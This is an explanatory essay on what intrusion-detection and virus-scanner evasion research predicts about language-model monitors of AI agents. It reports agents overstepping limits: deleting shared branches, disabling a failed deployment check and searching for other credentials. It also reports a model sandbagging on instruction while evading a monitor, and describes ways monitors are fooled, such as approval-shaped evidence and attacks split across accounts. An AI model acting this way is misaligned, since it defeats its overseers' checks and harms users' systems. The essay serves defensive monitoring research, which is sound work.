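# Intrusion-detection evasion, virus scanners and the confused deputy as precedents for attacks on AI monitors

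## Detectors, monitors and what makes a precedent apply

Intrusion detection is the practice of watching activity on a computer or network for signs of break-ins or misuse. Software has done much of this watching since the 1980s. Virus scanners, which search a computer's files for harmful code, developed over the same decades, as did the skills of the people writing attacks and viruses to get past both. AI companies now have a related problem, because they run language models that carry out tasks on real computers, sometimes for hours without a person looking on, and use other language models to watch them. Parts of the older history probably do predict how these newer monitors will succeed and fail. Other parts arose from conditions that don't exist when one language model watches another, and telling the two apart takes some knowledge of how each kind of system works.

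### Intrusion detectors and virus scanners

A detector is any program that watches activity and raises an alarm, or blocks the activity, when it classifies something as harmful. The idea goes back at least to James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980). Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* dates the field from that study. The firm's customer already kept audit trails, which are logs of who used which files and programs and when. But the logs came from the accounting system, and most of them went to data-processing staff. The firm proposed using the logs to work out what normal use looked like, and having a program alert security officers to departures from it.

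*Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bace and Mell, 2001), a guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an intrusion-detection system as having three parts: information sources, analysis and response. People most often classify detectors by their information source. A host detector runs on a single computer and reads its logs, running programs and files. It can establish which user and which process did what, and whether an attempted attack worked. It can also work when network traffic is encrypted, because it has access to the data before encryption or after decryption. However, running on the monitored computer has drawbacks. Somebody has to manage a copy on every machine, and an intruder who takes over a machine may switch off its detector as part of the attack.

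A network detector monitors the traffic between computers instead. A few well-placed ones can cover a large network, and many attackers will never notice them. They cannot read encrypted traffic, though, and they can fall behind when the network is busy. Most can detect only that an attack began, so an administrator has to check each target by hand.

A virus scanner is much like a host detector with a narrower job. In its classic form, it runs on the computer it protects and compares files, as they arrive or as someone opens them, with stored fragments of known viruses. This is a form of signature detection, which raises an alarm when activity matches a stored description of a known attack. Bace and Mell credit the method with few false alarms and with identifying the particular tool an attacker used, which helps staff decide what to fix first. However, it detects only attacks that somebody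 has already described, and many signatures are so exact that a small variation evades them. Wagner and Soto (2002) thought this weakness so easy to exploit that they left signature detectors out of their study, *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*.

An anomaly detector learns what normal behaviour looks like and raises an alarm when activity departs from it, so it can catch attacks that nobody has seen before. It also raises many false alarms, because computer use varies widely, and it needs long records of ordinary activity to learn from. Axelsson adds that an attacker may be able to train the detector gradually to accept illegitimate activity as normal. Commercial products around 2001 relied mostly on signatures, with a little anomaly detection.

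Viljanen's *A Survey of Application Level Intrusion Detection* (2004) describes a virus that gets past all of these defences without any disguise. It reaches an office computer before the antivirus company has distributed a signature for it, and starts mailing copies of itself to everyone in the address book. The network detector lets the messages through because its rules allow outgoing mail, and the host detector on the company's mail server lets them through because mail from a trusted machine is normal. Detection is harder against a deliberate opponent, which is why Wagner and Soto compare security to chess. A detector that catches today's attacks may stop working once it becomes popular, because attackers will then change their methods to evade it. Their mimicry attack, which makes harmful activity look normal, is an example of such a change.

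### The four outcomes of detection

Each event a detector examines has one of four outcomes. If the event is harmful, the detector either raises an alarm (a true alarm, or true positive) or stays silent (a miss, or false negative). If the event is harmless, the detector either raises an alarm (a false alarm, or false positive) or stays silent (a true negative). A working detector produces true negatives nearly all the time. Much of the literature uses the "positive" and "negative" terms.

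The detection rate is the share of harmful events that raise an alarm, and the miss rate is the share that do not. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless events that raise one. A more suspicious setting usually lowers the miss rate and raises the false alarm rate, so readers can learn little about a detector from only one of the two. The probability that an alarm is true also depends on how rare harmful events are among everything the detector examines, so the person who receives an alarm cannot work it out from these rates alone.

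### Agents and the models that watch them

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is a typical one. In its original default mode, it asked the user before running a command or changing a file, which made the user the detector. This worked badly. Users approve 97 percent of such requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), so many of them are probably clicking without reading. Anthropic responded with "auto mode", in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. Claude Code Docs' *Choose a permission mode* now lists it as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor.

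The second model is a monitor, a language model used as a detector to watch the behaviour of an AI agent. What it can catch depends first on what it reads, and designers have chosen different inputs.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a monitor that reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the actual commands. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot talk the monitor into a bad decision with a plausible excuse. It also removes tool results, such as the text of a web page, because hostile instructions usually enter that way. The monitor therefore has to judge an action against what the user asked for, without some useful background. For example, if the agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, the monitor cannot tell whether the agent looked the name up or made it up. Many actions,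 such as reading a file or editing one inside the project folder, go through without the monitor's review.

OpenAI has given its monitors more material to examine. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that worked on its own for very long periods and a monitor that follows the whole session, because each step may look acceptable on its own while the sequence produces a result the user would never have approved. A monitor can also read the agent's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts. OpenAI has relied on this a good deal, but in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) it expects models to become harder to monitor this way as they become more intelligent. The evidence is indirect, since the researchers measured how well models reason without a written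 chain of thought and how far models can control what they write in it, and they call both imperfect proxies for monitorability.

Monitoring a model's actions catches different failures from monitoring its reasoning. A model that hides its reasons can still trigger a rule when it acts, and Anthropic points out that harmless-looking actions may come with reasoning that reveals their purpose. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that starts with probes on the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it runs. The next layers are, in order, a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally people.

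A monitor that finds something can warn, block or call a person. Auto mode does all three, using a separate detector for the warnings. The detector scans what the tools return and adds a warning to the agent's context if a text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. The monitor itself blocks commands, and the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops and hands over to the user, or ends the process if no user is present. OpenAI's monitor for long sessions can pause the work and alert the user, who can resume it after a false alarm.

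A monitor's timing limits these options. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes an earlier OpenAI system that reviewed sessions after they had ended and passed suspicious ones to human reviewers. Such a monitor can alert a person, but it runs too late to block any action in the session. Intrusion detection has long had the same divide between passive systems that only report and active ones that cut a connection.

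### Four sources of dangerous action

Anthropic names four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous.

The first source is overeagerness, where the agent works on the user's problem but goes further than the user would allow. In one case from the company's incident log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a program's code, and the agent set about deleting branches on the shared server. The second is honest mistakes, as when the agent mistakes a shared resource for a test copy and misjudges how much damage an action can do. The third is prompt injection, which is text placed in material a model reads that the model treats as an instruction. The fourth is a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not see this last kind in practice, but by September it had judged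 some of its models' behaviour misaligned.

Only prompt injection and misalignment involve an adversary. This matters because the history of evading detectors is about adversaries. James P. Anderson Co. already distinguished a "threat", a deliberate attempt, from a "risk", an accident caused by faulty hardware or software. Detectors do catch accidents. NIST's *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007) gives the example of a user who mistypes an address and tries to connect to somebody else's system. But neither that user nor an agent that has confused two databases studies the detector and tries again in a way that is harder to detect.

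In prompt injection, the adversary is an outsider who plants text on a web page or in a file and never touches the user's computer. He is fairly similar to the classic intruder, except that the agent acts for him, using access the user has granted. With a misaligned model, the adversary is the monitored program itself, which has legitimate access. The closest precedent in the older literature is the dishonest employee.

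This distinction is less clear in practice. OpenAI's long-running model sometimes got around restrictions in order to finish a task, where earlier models had given up and returned to the user. Such an agent can look much like an opponent to a detector, even though nobody intends to harm the user. So for some purposes, the motive matters less than whether the agent changes its behaviour when something blocks it.

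### When a lesson transfers

Security advice goes out of date even in its own field. Scarfone and Mell's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2012) never got beyond a draft, and NIST retired it in 2022 because the comments it had gathered no longer applied to the relevant threats. The gap between intrusion detectors and language-model monitors is larger, and a shared vocabulary of attacks, alarms and evasion can hide it. A lesson transfers from one to the other only if the mechanism that produced it is present in both.

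James P. Anderson Co. used the term "masquerader" for someone who works under another person's account, and advised looking for "extra" use. The masquerader's activity comes on top of the owner's usual activity, so the log shows work at odd hours, unusual amounts of data or unfamiliar files. This method depends on the owner having steady habits and the second user adding to them.

A misaligned agent does not meet the second condition for the 1980 advice, because there is no second user and the harm may be part of the work the agent was going to do anyway. It may well not meet the first condition either, since it can repair a web page in one session and move a database at three in the morning in the next. The 1980 study acknowledges that an alarm for odd hours is useless when a user's normal hours are any hour of any day. Both conditions hold, and the advice is sound, when an agent does the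 same routine job every night and a thief steals its credentials and uses them from another machine.

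## Mimicry: harmful behaviour that looks normal

Anomaly detection relies on attacks looking unusual, so a mimicry attack is designed to look normal. Most of what researchers know about these attacks comes from work on detectors that monitor a program's system calls, the requests it makes to the operating system to open a file, send data or start another program.

### A detector that learns short runs

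Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues proposed the original version in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), modelling it on how the immune system distinguishes the body's own cells from foreign ones. They reasoned that a program is unlikely to damage a system without making system calls. The complete list of calls from a session is probably new, but short sequences of calls repeat often because the program's code does not change. They watched only privileged programs, which can access more of the machine than ordinary ones and behave more steadily than people do.

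During training, the detector slides a window a few calls long over a record of normal activity and stores in a database which calls follow which inside the window. Afterwards, it slides the same window over new activity and counts a mismatch for each combination missing from the database. It ignores timing and the arguments of each call, such as the name of the file to open.

Forrest and colleagues built their main database by sending 112 artificial messages through sendmail, a mail program. The messages produced over 1.5 million system calls, but with a window of six the database held only about 1,500 entries, and they estimated that it covered about one in two million of the possible patterns. Other common programs differed from sendmail in about 5 to 32 percent of comparisons, while successful attacks on sendmail and a printing program produced mismatches in only 0.3 to 4.2 percent. The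 researchers set no alarm threshold and had not yet tried the method on a mail server in daily use, so these results are weak evidence about false alarms.

They also described attacks that they expected to miss. In one type, an intruder seizes a file just after a privileged program creates it and before the program restricts access to it. The program still makes its normal calls. The detector would probably also miss an intruder who uses another person's account. Neither intruder has to disguise anything, because the watched program behaves normally.

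### When the accepted and the harmful overlap

An attacker who knows what the detector accepts can try to design an attack that it will accept. Wagner and Soto describe this problem using sets of traces, where a trace is the sequence of calls a program makes. Let A be the set of traces that the detector accepts without an alarm, and let H be the set of traces that do the harm the attacker wants. A mimicry attack is any trace in both sets, so the detector is secure against mimicry only if the sets have no trace in common (A ∩ H = ∅).

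For example, suppose a program makes four kinds of call, a, b, c and d, and a detector learns from two normal traces, "a b c" and "b d". With a window of two, it stores the pairs ab, bc and bd. The trace "a b d" never occurred in training, but the detector accepts it because it has stored both of its pairs, ab and bd. If "a b d" does harm, it belongs to both A and H.

A window of three would catch "a b d", because the only run of three in the training data was "a b c". But the detector would raise the same alarm if "a b d" were harmless and had just not occurred during training, because nothing in the database distinguishes the two cases.

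In *Why 6?*, Tan and Maxion tested stide, a successor to the 1996 detector, on artificial data. They inserted runs that were new as a whole but made up entirely of familiar shorter runs, like "a b d". The inserted runs were two to nine calls long, and the windows were two to fifteen. The general rule was that stide detected a run only when the window was at least as long as the run. This explained that researchers had needed a window of six because the shortest unfamiliar run in one recorded attack in the standard test data was six calls long. Another attack might need a longer window. A second detector, which estimated how probable each call was given the ones before it, caught the inserted runs even with short windows, because Tan and Maxion had built them from rare pieces.

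Longer windows have a drawback, however. *Lookahead Pairs and Full Sequences* (Inoue and Somayaji, 2007) measured it on records from a server that translates internet names into addresses, with 21 days of training and 12 of testing. The paper compared two ways of storing what the detector has learned. Stide stores whole runs of calls and accepts only exact copies of them. The 1996 detector stored look-ahead pairs. For each call, it recorded which others had appeared one place away, two places away and so on, and it accepted any mixture of these. The two methods are identical for a window of two but diverge quickly as the window grows.

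| Window length | False alarms per day, whole runs | False alarms per day, look-ahead pairs | Runs accepted, whole runs | Runs accepted, look-ahead pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 345 | 1,850 |
| 6 | 9 | 0.3 | 958 | 9.4 million |
| 10 | 34 | 0.9 | 2,440 | 2.7 trillion |

Look-ahead pairs raise fewer false alarms because they accept an enormous number of runs that never occurred in training. Inoue and Somayaji acknowledge that this may make mimicry easier. They suggest using longer windows to compensate, since pairs raise relatively few false alarms even then.

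For detectors of this type, a program can work out whether A and H overlap. The verdict on each call depends only on the last few calls, so a finite set of rules describes A completely. If H has a similar description, standard methods will find a common member or establish that there is none. In Wagner and Soto's cases, this took less than a second. But somebody has to describe H by listing the different ways of doing the harm, and finding no overlap rules out only the ways on that list.

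### The experiment with pH

Wagner and Soto tried the method on pH, a detector that Somayaji (2002) described in *Operating System Stability and Security through Process Homeostasis*. pH extends Linux, storing look-ahead pairs and slowing a program down when it behaves unusually. Each mismatch among the last 128 calls doubles the delay, so a few mismatches have little effect but a cluster can bring the program to a standstill. Wagner and Soto had wanted to examine other detectors too, but pH was the only working one whose source code they could download.

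They trained pH for two days on one server program, which handled hundreds of large file downloads in that time. Then they picked an existing attack on that program, more or less at random, and confirmed that pH detected it. They first searched for versions of the attack that pH would accept, with harmless calls inserted between the steps. They found none, because some steps used calls that the attack could not reach without a mismatch, however many harmless calls surrounded them.

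Wagner and Soto then revised the attack by hand. They dropped the steps that caused the trouble and chose a somewhat different harm, which they thought would satisfy an attacker just as well. After a few hours of work with the search program, they had a variant with no mismatches, so making pH less tolerant of occasional mismatches would not have helped. Stide, which is stricter than pH because it stores whole runs, also accepted the sequence.

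The first search correctly found no overlap between A and H, but its description of H covered only one route to the harm. A defender who stopped there would have wrongly concluded that pH was safe from this attack.

The experiment was small, and the researchers acknowledged its limits. They never turned the sequence into a working attack or ran it against a machine that pH was protecting. They had to change the original attack, and they admitted that the example would have been more convincing without this change. They tested one attack on one program, using one detector and one operating system in one configuration. They thought this was enough to show that a risk existed but not how large it was. They did not study how much skill or effort an attacker would need, or how many of the weaknesses in real programs would give an attacker enough control to carry out the whole sequence.

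Wagner and Soto also assumed that the attacker knows how the detector works and can guess most of its database. Forrest and colleagues, by contrast, had expected each site's database to be different, so an intrusion that worked at one site might fail at another. Wagner and Soto thought that machines with the same software would produce similar databases, but they did not measure this either.

The training data probably made the attack harder. It consisted only of file downloads, which give a narrow picture of normal behaviour, so A is small. A server with more varied users would have had a larger database and would probably have accepted more variants.

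### Replies to mimicry, and their costs

Wagner and Soto advised designers to record more about each call, including its arguments and whether it failed, and to keep the database of normal behaviour as small and precise as possible. Much of the later work followed this advice.

System-call arguments were an obvious place to start, because a detector that ignores them cannot distinguish a program opening its usual file from one opening a list of passwords. Kruegel, Mutz and colleagues (2003), in *On the Detection of Anomalous System Call Arguments*, built a detector that learns what arguments normally look like, and Mutz, Valeur and colleagues developed it further in *Anomalous System Call Detection*. For each kind of call, several models learn features such as a text argument's length, mix of characters and structure.

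The simplest model measures length. During training, it calculates the average argument length μ and the variance σ². It then gives any argument of above-average length l the score σ²/(l − μ)², which is an upper bound on the probability of a deviation that large. If file names average 20 characters with a variance of 25, a name of 70 characters scores 25/50², or 0.01. The detector combines its models' scores and raises an alarm if the call is more likely than not to be abnormal. On a standard test set from 1999, it detected all 25 attacks that exploited a fault in a program, with 39 false alarms. A detector based on whole runs missed three of those attacks and raised 208 false alarms.

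Mutz and colleagues also tested an attack that they describe as the basis of Wagner and Soto's, and their detector flagged 86 of its calls. As they point out, padding would not have hidden any of these, because the detector checks each call separately, regardless of their order. But they ran the attack undisguised, and 84 of the 86 alarms came from a single kind of call that Wagner and Soto's final variant no longer used. The experiment therefore shows that argument checking defeats padding, but not that the detector would have caught the variant that got past pH. Mutz and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may be able to imitate normal arguments as well, and suggest running their detector alongside one that checks sequences, so that an attacker would have to get past both.

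A detector can also record where in the program a call comes from. Gao, Reiter and Song, in *On Gray-Box Program Tracking for Anomaly Detection*, compared many detector designs. Some recorded only the calls, while others also recorded return addresses, which mark where the program will resume once each unfinished function ends and so show how it reached the call. The designs also differed in how much history they kept. The researchers trained them on four configurations of web and file servers, then searched exhaustively for the shortest trace that a detector would accept and that contained a given harmful sequence.

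More precise models made mimicry harder and sometimes ruled it out. In one configuration of the Apache web server, a detector that used return addresses and one earlier step accepted an attack of 28 calls. When it used two earlier steps, the search found no attack that it would accept. In a separate test, collecting the addresses increased running time by less than 6 percent. But Gao and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls the program can forge the addresses. They still recommend checking them, because forged addresses take up space and the attacker often has very little room for his code. Their comparison assumes complete training data, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the more precise models would raise in practice.

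The break-in itself can also expose the attacker. Wagner and Soto assumed that he could take control of the program without making any unusual calls, though they acknowledged that this is not always possible. In later experiments on four Linux programs, one of them a file server of the same family, the break-in often looked abnormal. Even if everything after it had looked normal, mismatches from the break-in alone would have made up about 3 percent of the record for one program and 25 percent for another. An attacker can rewrite what follows the break-in fairly freely, but to change the break-in he usually has to find another way in. With a detector like pH, the growing delays may also stop him before he reaches the part he has disguised.

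Cavallaro and Sekar (2011) mention a later and more versatile mimicry attack that could defeat many earlier system-call detectors, because all of them ignored the arguments of operations that read and write data. They responded by tracking where the data came from. Overhead was a problem throughout, and Mutz, Robertson and colleagues (2007), in *Exploiting Execution Context for the Detection of Anomalous System Calls*, complained that existing techniques were either open to evasion or had too much overhead to be practical.

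Inoue and Somayaji argued in *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?* (2006) that the field focused too much on mimicry. A practical detector observes only a few features of what a program does, so it treats many different machine states as the same, and some of the states it accepts will be unsafe. Designers can reduce this overlap by having the detector observe more features, but it then needs more training and raises more false alarms when people change how they use the program.

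Some designers avoided the false alarms by deriving the accepted behaviour from the program's code instead of from observation. Such a detector accepts everything the code allows, so it cannot detect an attack that misuses a feature the program already has. Most of the attacks in the 1996 experiments did this. Inoue and Somayaji judge that only one of the attacks could reasonably have been turned into a mimicry attack, and that it was also the only successful one that code-based detectors could have caught. Somayaji is not a neutral judge, since he helped to develop the original detector and wrote pH, but readers can easily check the point about coverage against the list of attacks. Inoue and Somayaji recommend several simple detectors that observe different things, each tuned for few false alarms.

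### A monitor that reads for meaning

Wagner and Soto's definition applies to any detector, including a language model. A monitor accepts some sessions and stops others, and mimicry is possible if any of the accepted sessions do harm. But their method of searching for an overlap is much harder to apply to a language model, because it relied on a list of short runs that described A completely, and nobody has a comparable description of what a language model will accept. Developers can look for harmful sessions that get past a monitor, but they cannot use this method to show that there are none.

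A is also likely to be much larger for an agent. A mail program has fixed code and does a limited range of things, so 1,500 entries were enough to describe it. An agent's behaviour is much less regular, and a monitor that blocked everything unfamiliar would make the agent useless.

Padding an attack with steps that do nothing works much less well against an AI monitor. It fools a sequence matcher, which records only the order of calls, by changing that order without changing the calls' effect. An AI monitor can consider the effect, so the extra steps need not change its judgement. Anthropic instructs the monitor in Claude Code's auto mode to judge an action by its real-world impact, not by the surface text of the command. The monitor is supposed to evaluate the contents of any script the agent writes and then runs, and to treat a chain of commands as a single action.

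A language model may not follow its instructions perfectly, but Anthropic's tests give some reason to think that disguise is not this monitor's main problem. The monitor missed a smaller share of a thousand artificial attempts to send data out, many of them obfuscated, than of the real cases of overeagerness. The two sets differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The finding about break-ins carries over to prompt injection, which also has an opening phase, since the hostile text has to reach the agent before the agent can act on it. But a misaligned model does not have to break in, so there may be no abnormal beginning for a detector to find.

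### Harm that resembles permitted work

The real cases came from sessions in which Anthropic employees refused an action or someone flagged it afterwards. There were only 52, because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in an actual session before anyone can record it. In one example from the company's incident log, an agent tried to deploy software, failed a preliminary check and tried again with the check turned off. In another, an agent could not log in to a service and started searching the machine for other credentials. Both actions look like ordinary problem-solving, and neither has hostile reasoning behind it for a monitor to find.

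In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly identified the dangerous action (a deletion, a change to shared infrastructure or a forced update that overwrites a project's history) but wrongly concluded that the user had approved it. For example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the monitor took this as permission to overwrite the history, which the user had never mentioned. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the monitor treated that approval as standing permission. Anthropic describes the monitor as finding "approval-shaped evidence" without checking that it covers everything the action would affect.

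There are too few cases to put much weight on the exact proportions, but the mechanism is quite clear. It resembles the weakness Wagner and Soto found in detectors that ignore arguments. Such a detector checks whether opening a file is normal at this point, but not which file is opened. Similarly, the monitor checks that the user approved something of this kind, but doesn't check carefully enough what the approval covered. In both cases, harmful activity gets through because it matches permitted activity on the features the detector examines closely.

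Wagner and Soto's attacker has to study the detector and search for a sequence that it will accept, whereas an overeager agent isn't trying to deceive the monitor. The agent looks as if it is doing authorised work because it mostly is, and the harmful action is one more step towards what the user asked for. "Mimicry" is therefore a slightly misleading word for these errors. They satisfy the formal definition, since the session is both accepted and harmful, but they do not show how well the monitor would detect a model that chose its actions to get past it. Such a model might well benefit from the same weakness.

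Several defences against mimicry rely on hiding information from the attacker. Gao and colleagues, for instance, suggest shuffling a program's layout in memory so that the attacker does not know which addresses to forge. Such secrecy does not help against an agent that isn't trying to evade anything. Greater precision should help, as it did with system calls, and Anthropic's instructions to the monitor are already strict. Under them, anything the agent decides for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and asking whether something can be fixed does not count as a request to fix it.

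The monitor faces the same trade-off. A version that saw the agent's actions but not the user's messages missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had clearly requested. As of March 2026, Anthropic had also tried rewording the instructions to correct the consent errors, but had not found a wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Greater precision may also have limits. Designers could improve their detectors by collecting the arguments of system calls, because those arguments exist whether or not a detector records them. But the same deletion can be harmful or welcome depending on what the user wanted, and a user who asks for a tidy-up may never have considered whether that includes overwriting the project's history. In that case, the monitor cannot determine consent from the session, so somebody has to ask the user. Auto mode was meant to avoid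 that interruption, though Anthropic still advises careful human review for work on high-stakes infrastructure.

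## When the detector sees something other than what happens

Auto mode's monitor usually recognised dangerous actions but misjudged the user's consent. A detector can also fail earlier, because its information about what happened is wrong or missing. The observation gap is the difference between what a detector observes and what happens on the system it protects.

What a detector sees can differ from what happens in three main ways. The detector may interpret data differently from the computer that receives it. Harm may leave no marks in the data the detector reads, or only marks that look harmless individually. And a program may behave differently when it is being watched.

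### Two readings of the same data

Computers send messages across a network in small pieces called packets, which the receiving computer reassembles. A network detector copies the packets as they pass, rebuilds the message and searches it for signs of an attack. It therefore has to predict what the receiving computer will do with each packet. Ptacek and Newsham (1998) argued in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* that it cannot do this reliably because the packets do not carry enough information.

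The detector often sits at a different point on the network from its target, so a packet it copies may never reach the target. Operating systems also differ in which faulty packets they accept. Even a detector configured for every operating system on the site could not easily detect that one computer had run out of memory and was discarding whatever it received.

Ptacek and Newsham described two ways to exploit these differences. In an insertion attack, the detector accepts data that the target discards, and the extra data breaks up the pattern the detector is looking for. In an evasion attack, the target accepts data that the detector discards, so the detector's copy of the message lacks part of the attack. In both cases the stored signature may be correct, but the detector compares it with a different message from the one the target accepted. Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular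 commercial detectors. All four were vulnerable to both attacks, and to attacks that overload or crash the detector, after which traffic continues unmonitored.

Handley, Paxson and Kreibich, in *Network Intrusion Detection* (2001), separated the causes of the problem. Some detectors analyse traffic incompletely. For example, none of the four commercial systems correctly reassembled fragmented packets. Careful programming can fix this. But a detector may also lack information about how the target handles unusual data, or about the route between itself and the target, and better analysis cannot supply that information. An attacker can sometimes get it by probing the target.

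Handley and colleagues gave two reasons why flagging suspected attempts to exploit an ambiguity has limited value. The detector could report only that some attack might be in progress, not which one. Ordinary traffic also includes a fair amount of strange but harmless data, so many of these alarms would be false.

Handley and colleagues' remedy was a traffic normaliser, a device that sits in the path of incoming traffic and rewrites it so that it has only one interpretation. Suppose two packets are labelled as the same part of a message but have different contents. Some computers keep the first version and others keep the second. The normaliser replaces the contents of the second packet with those of the first, so the detector and the target receive the same text. This works whichever rule the target follows, because both rules now give the same result. They found more than 70 possible corrections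 of this general kind.

Normalisation has drawbacks. Some unusual packets are legal, and rewriting them breaks diagnostic tools that depend on them. The normaliser also has to store information about many open connections, and an attacker may try to exhaust its memory. It can protect itself by dropping connections, but then the attacker may be able to make it drop legitimate ones. After a restart, it has to handle connections that are already open without a record of how they began. If it only cleans incoming traffic, someone inside the site can still exploit ambiguities when attacking outside systems.

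The alternatives also had drawbacks. Running a detector on every computer removes the ambiguity but gives up the low-cost coverage that makes network detectors attractive. A database of how each computer behaves would be hard to build, and the detector could use it only with a model of every variant of every program on the site. A detector can also follow each interpretation separately, which works well when there are only a few. But if each of *n* packets has two interpretations, the message has 2ⁿ, which is more than a million for twenty packets.

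An AI monitor has a similar problem when a command's effect depends on something the monitor cannot read. Without tool results, for example, auto mode's monitor may be unable to determine what a file name refers to on the machine running the command. The network research suggests that better reasoning by the monitor won't fully solve this. But an agent's designers have an advantage over network administrators because they build the agent's tools. They could have a tool list the files a command would affect and send that list to the monitor before the command runs.

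A model's language can also be hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, reasons in a compressed style. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found more phrases with unclear meanings in Astra's reasoning than in that of earlier models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the institute expects that context would make some of these phrases understandable, but not all. A model's shorthand has no published standard like those a normaliser can often use to decide what a packet should look like.

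### Harm that leaves no mark

Even a detector that interprets its data perfectly can find only the harm that affects those data. Wagner and Soto pointed out that a detector of system calls cannot catch an attack that makes none. For instance, an attacker who controls a program can usually make it compute wrong results. They imagined a web browser that hides every headline about one political party, and a mail program that changes "is" to "isn't" in every third email from the chief executive. They thought that a detector could do little about such attacks, but that the harm to the rest of the system "appears to be limited".

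This reassurance does not apply well to AI agents. In 2002, a mail program had to make system calls to do much damage beyond its own messages. People rely on the content of an agent's work, such as program code or research results, so a wrong result can do serious harm without any suspicious command. OpenAI gives the example of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does poor work in safety research or in a test of its own abilities. Its actions can look just like those of a model that tried and failed.

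OpenAI tested this by instructing Astra to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. The model's accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, which was not shown the instruction, caught almost none of the sandbagging. A specialised monitor that read the chain of thought did better, but when OpenAI also told the model to avoid detection, that monitor caught less than 11 percent of Astra's sandbagged answers, compared with nearly all of those from GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. The test measures what Astra can do when instructed, so it is not evidence that the model sandbags on its own.

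Harm also goes unnoticed where no monitor is running. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI said that less than 0.1 percent of its internal coding traffic was outside its monitoring, mostly from bespoke or local setups. That percentage is a poor guide to the risk, because unusual activity may well be more common in unusual setups, and because it covers only coding traffic. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) that when its testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models practise tasks for rewards. For Astra, OpenAI extended monitoring to all activity in which the model uses tools, including training runs, evaluations and customers' sessions.

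Organisations outside the company may have less of a model's reasoning to read. The UK institute planned to monitor Astra through the reasoning summaries that OpenAI provides to users. In long simulated cyber exercises, up to 80 percent of these summaries were missing.

### Harm divided into harmless parts

A monitor may read every session and still miss harm that no single session contains. Ptacek and Newsham had already noted that simple detectors may miss an attack coordinated from several computers. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) studied an equivalent for AI agents, in which an attacker divides a harmful task among many user accounts. They cite a real campaign against thirty targets in which the organisers gave Claude Code small tasks that looked innocent or defensive. Anthropic identified the misuse by combining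 evidence from separate sessions.

Brown and colleagues built an attack of this kind for testing. A standard monitor, which judges one session at a time, caught it only a fifth as often as it caught earlier attacks. They then built a stateful monitor, which keeps information from earlier requests and uses it to judge new ones.

A standard monitor first gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The system then converts the request and its context into an embedding *e*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. Among the existing clusters of requests, it finds the one whose centre *c*ⱼ has the largest inner product ⟨*e*, *c*ⱼ⟩ with the embedding, which measures how similar the two are. If this value is below a threshold, the request starts a new cluster.

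Each cluster stores its suspicious requests, and the system adds up the highest scores. If four requests from different accounts each score 0.5, none may be suspicious enough to block, but their total of 2.0 might exceed the cluster's threshold. A second language model then reads the related requests together and decides whether to refuse the latest one. The system also consults this model when a single request looks suspicious, but not enough to refuse outright. Few requests need the second model, so about 99 percent of traffic has almost no extra delay.

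Brown and colleagues tested the monitor by hiding attacks among ordinary conversations. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of the harmful requests in it.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
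| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The stateful monitor also caught attacks about 30 percent earlier, but its advantage narrowed as the harmless traffic grew very large. Real services probably have far more than a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one. Refusing 1.47 percent of harmless conversations would also annoy many customers of a busy service.

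Six people with full access to the monitor then attacked successive versions of it for two months. They found that an attacker could sometimes disguise the connection between requests so that the monitor put them in different clusters. Ambiguous requests also stayed in its memory too long and caused false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the design to reduce both problems, but acknowledge that an attacker who works hard enough can still hide evidence. The monitor also unexpectedly caught repeated attempts to get a model to break its safety rules, because people reused variants of the same attempt across accounts.

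Clustering therefore depends on the pieces of an attack resembling one another. In all the experiments, someone had divided up a single cyberattack. A misaligned model might instead do harm during unrelated tasks for different users, and its actions might then have too little in common for the system to link them.

### Behaviour that changes under observation

Security companies receive thousands of new samples of malware (software written to do harm) a day, so they run each one automatically in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records what a program does. Malware authors have responded by writing programs that check for signs of a sandbox and, if they find any, usually hide their harmful functions or quit. In *Efficient Detection of Split Personalities in Malware* (2010), Balzarotti, Cova and colleagues looked for an efficient way to identify these programs.

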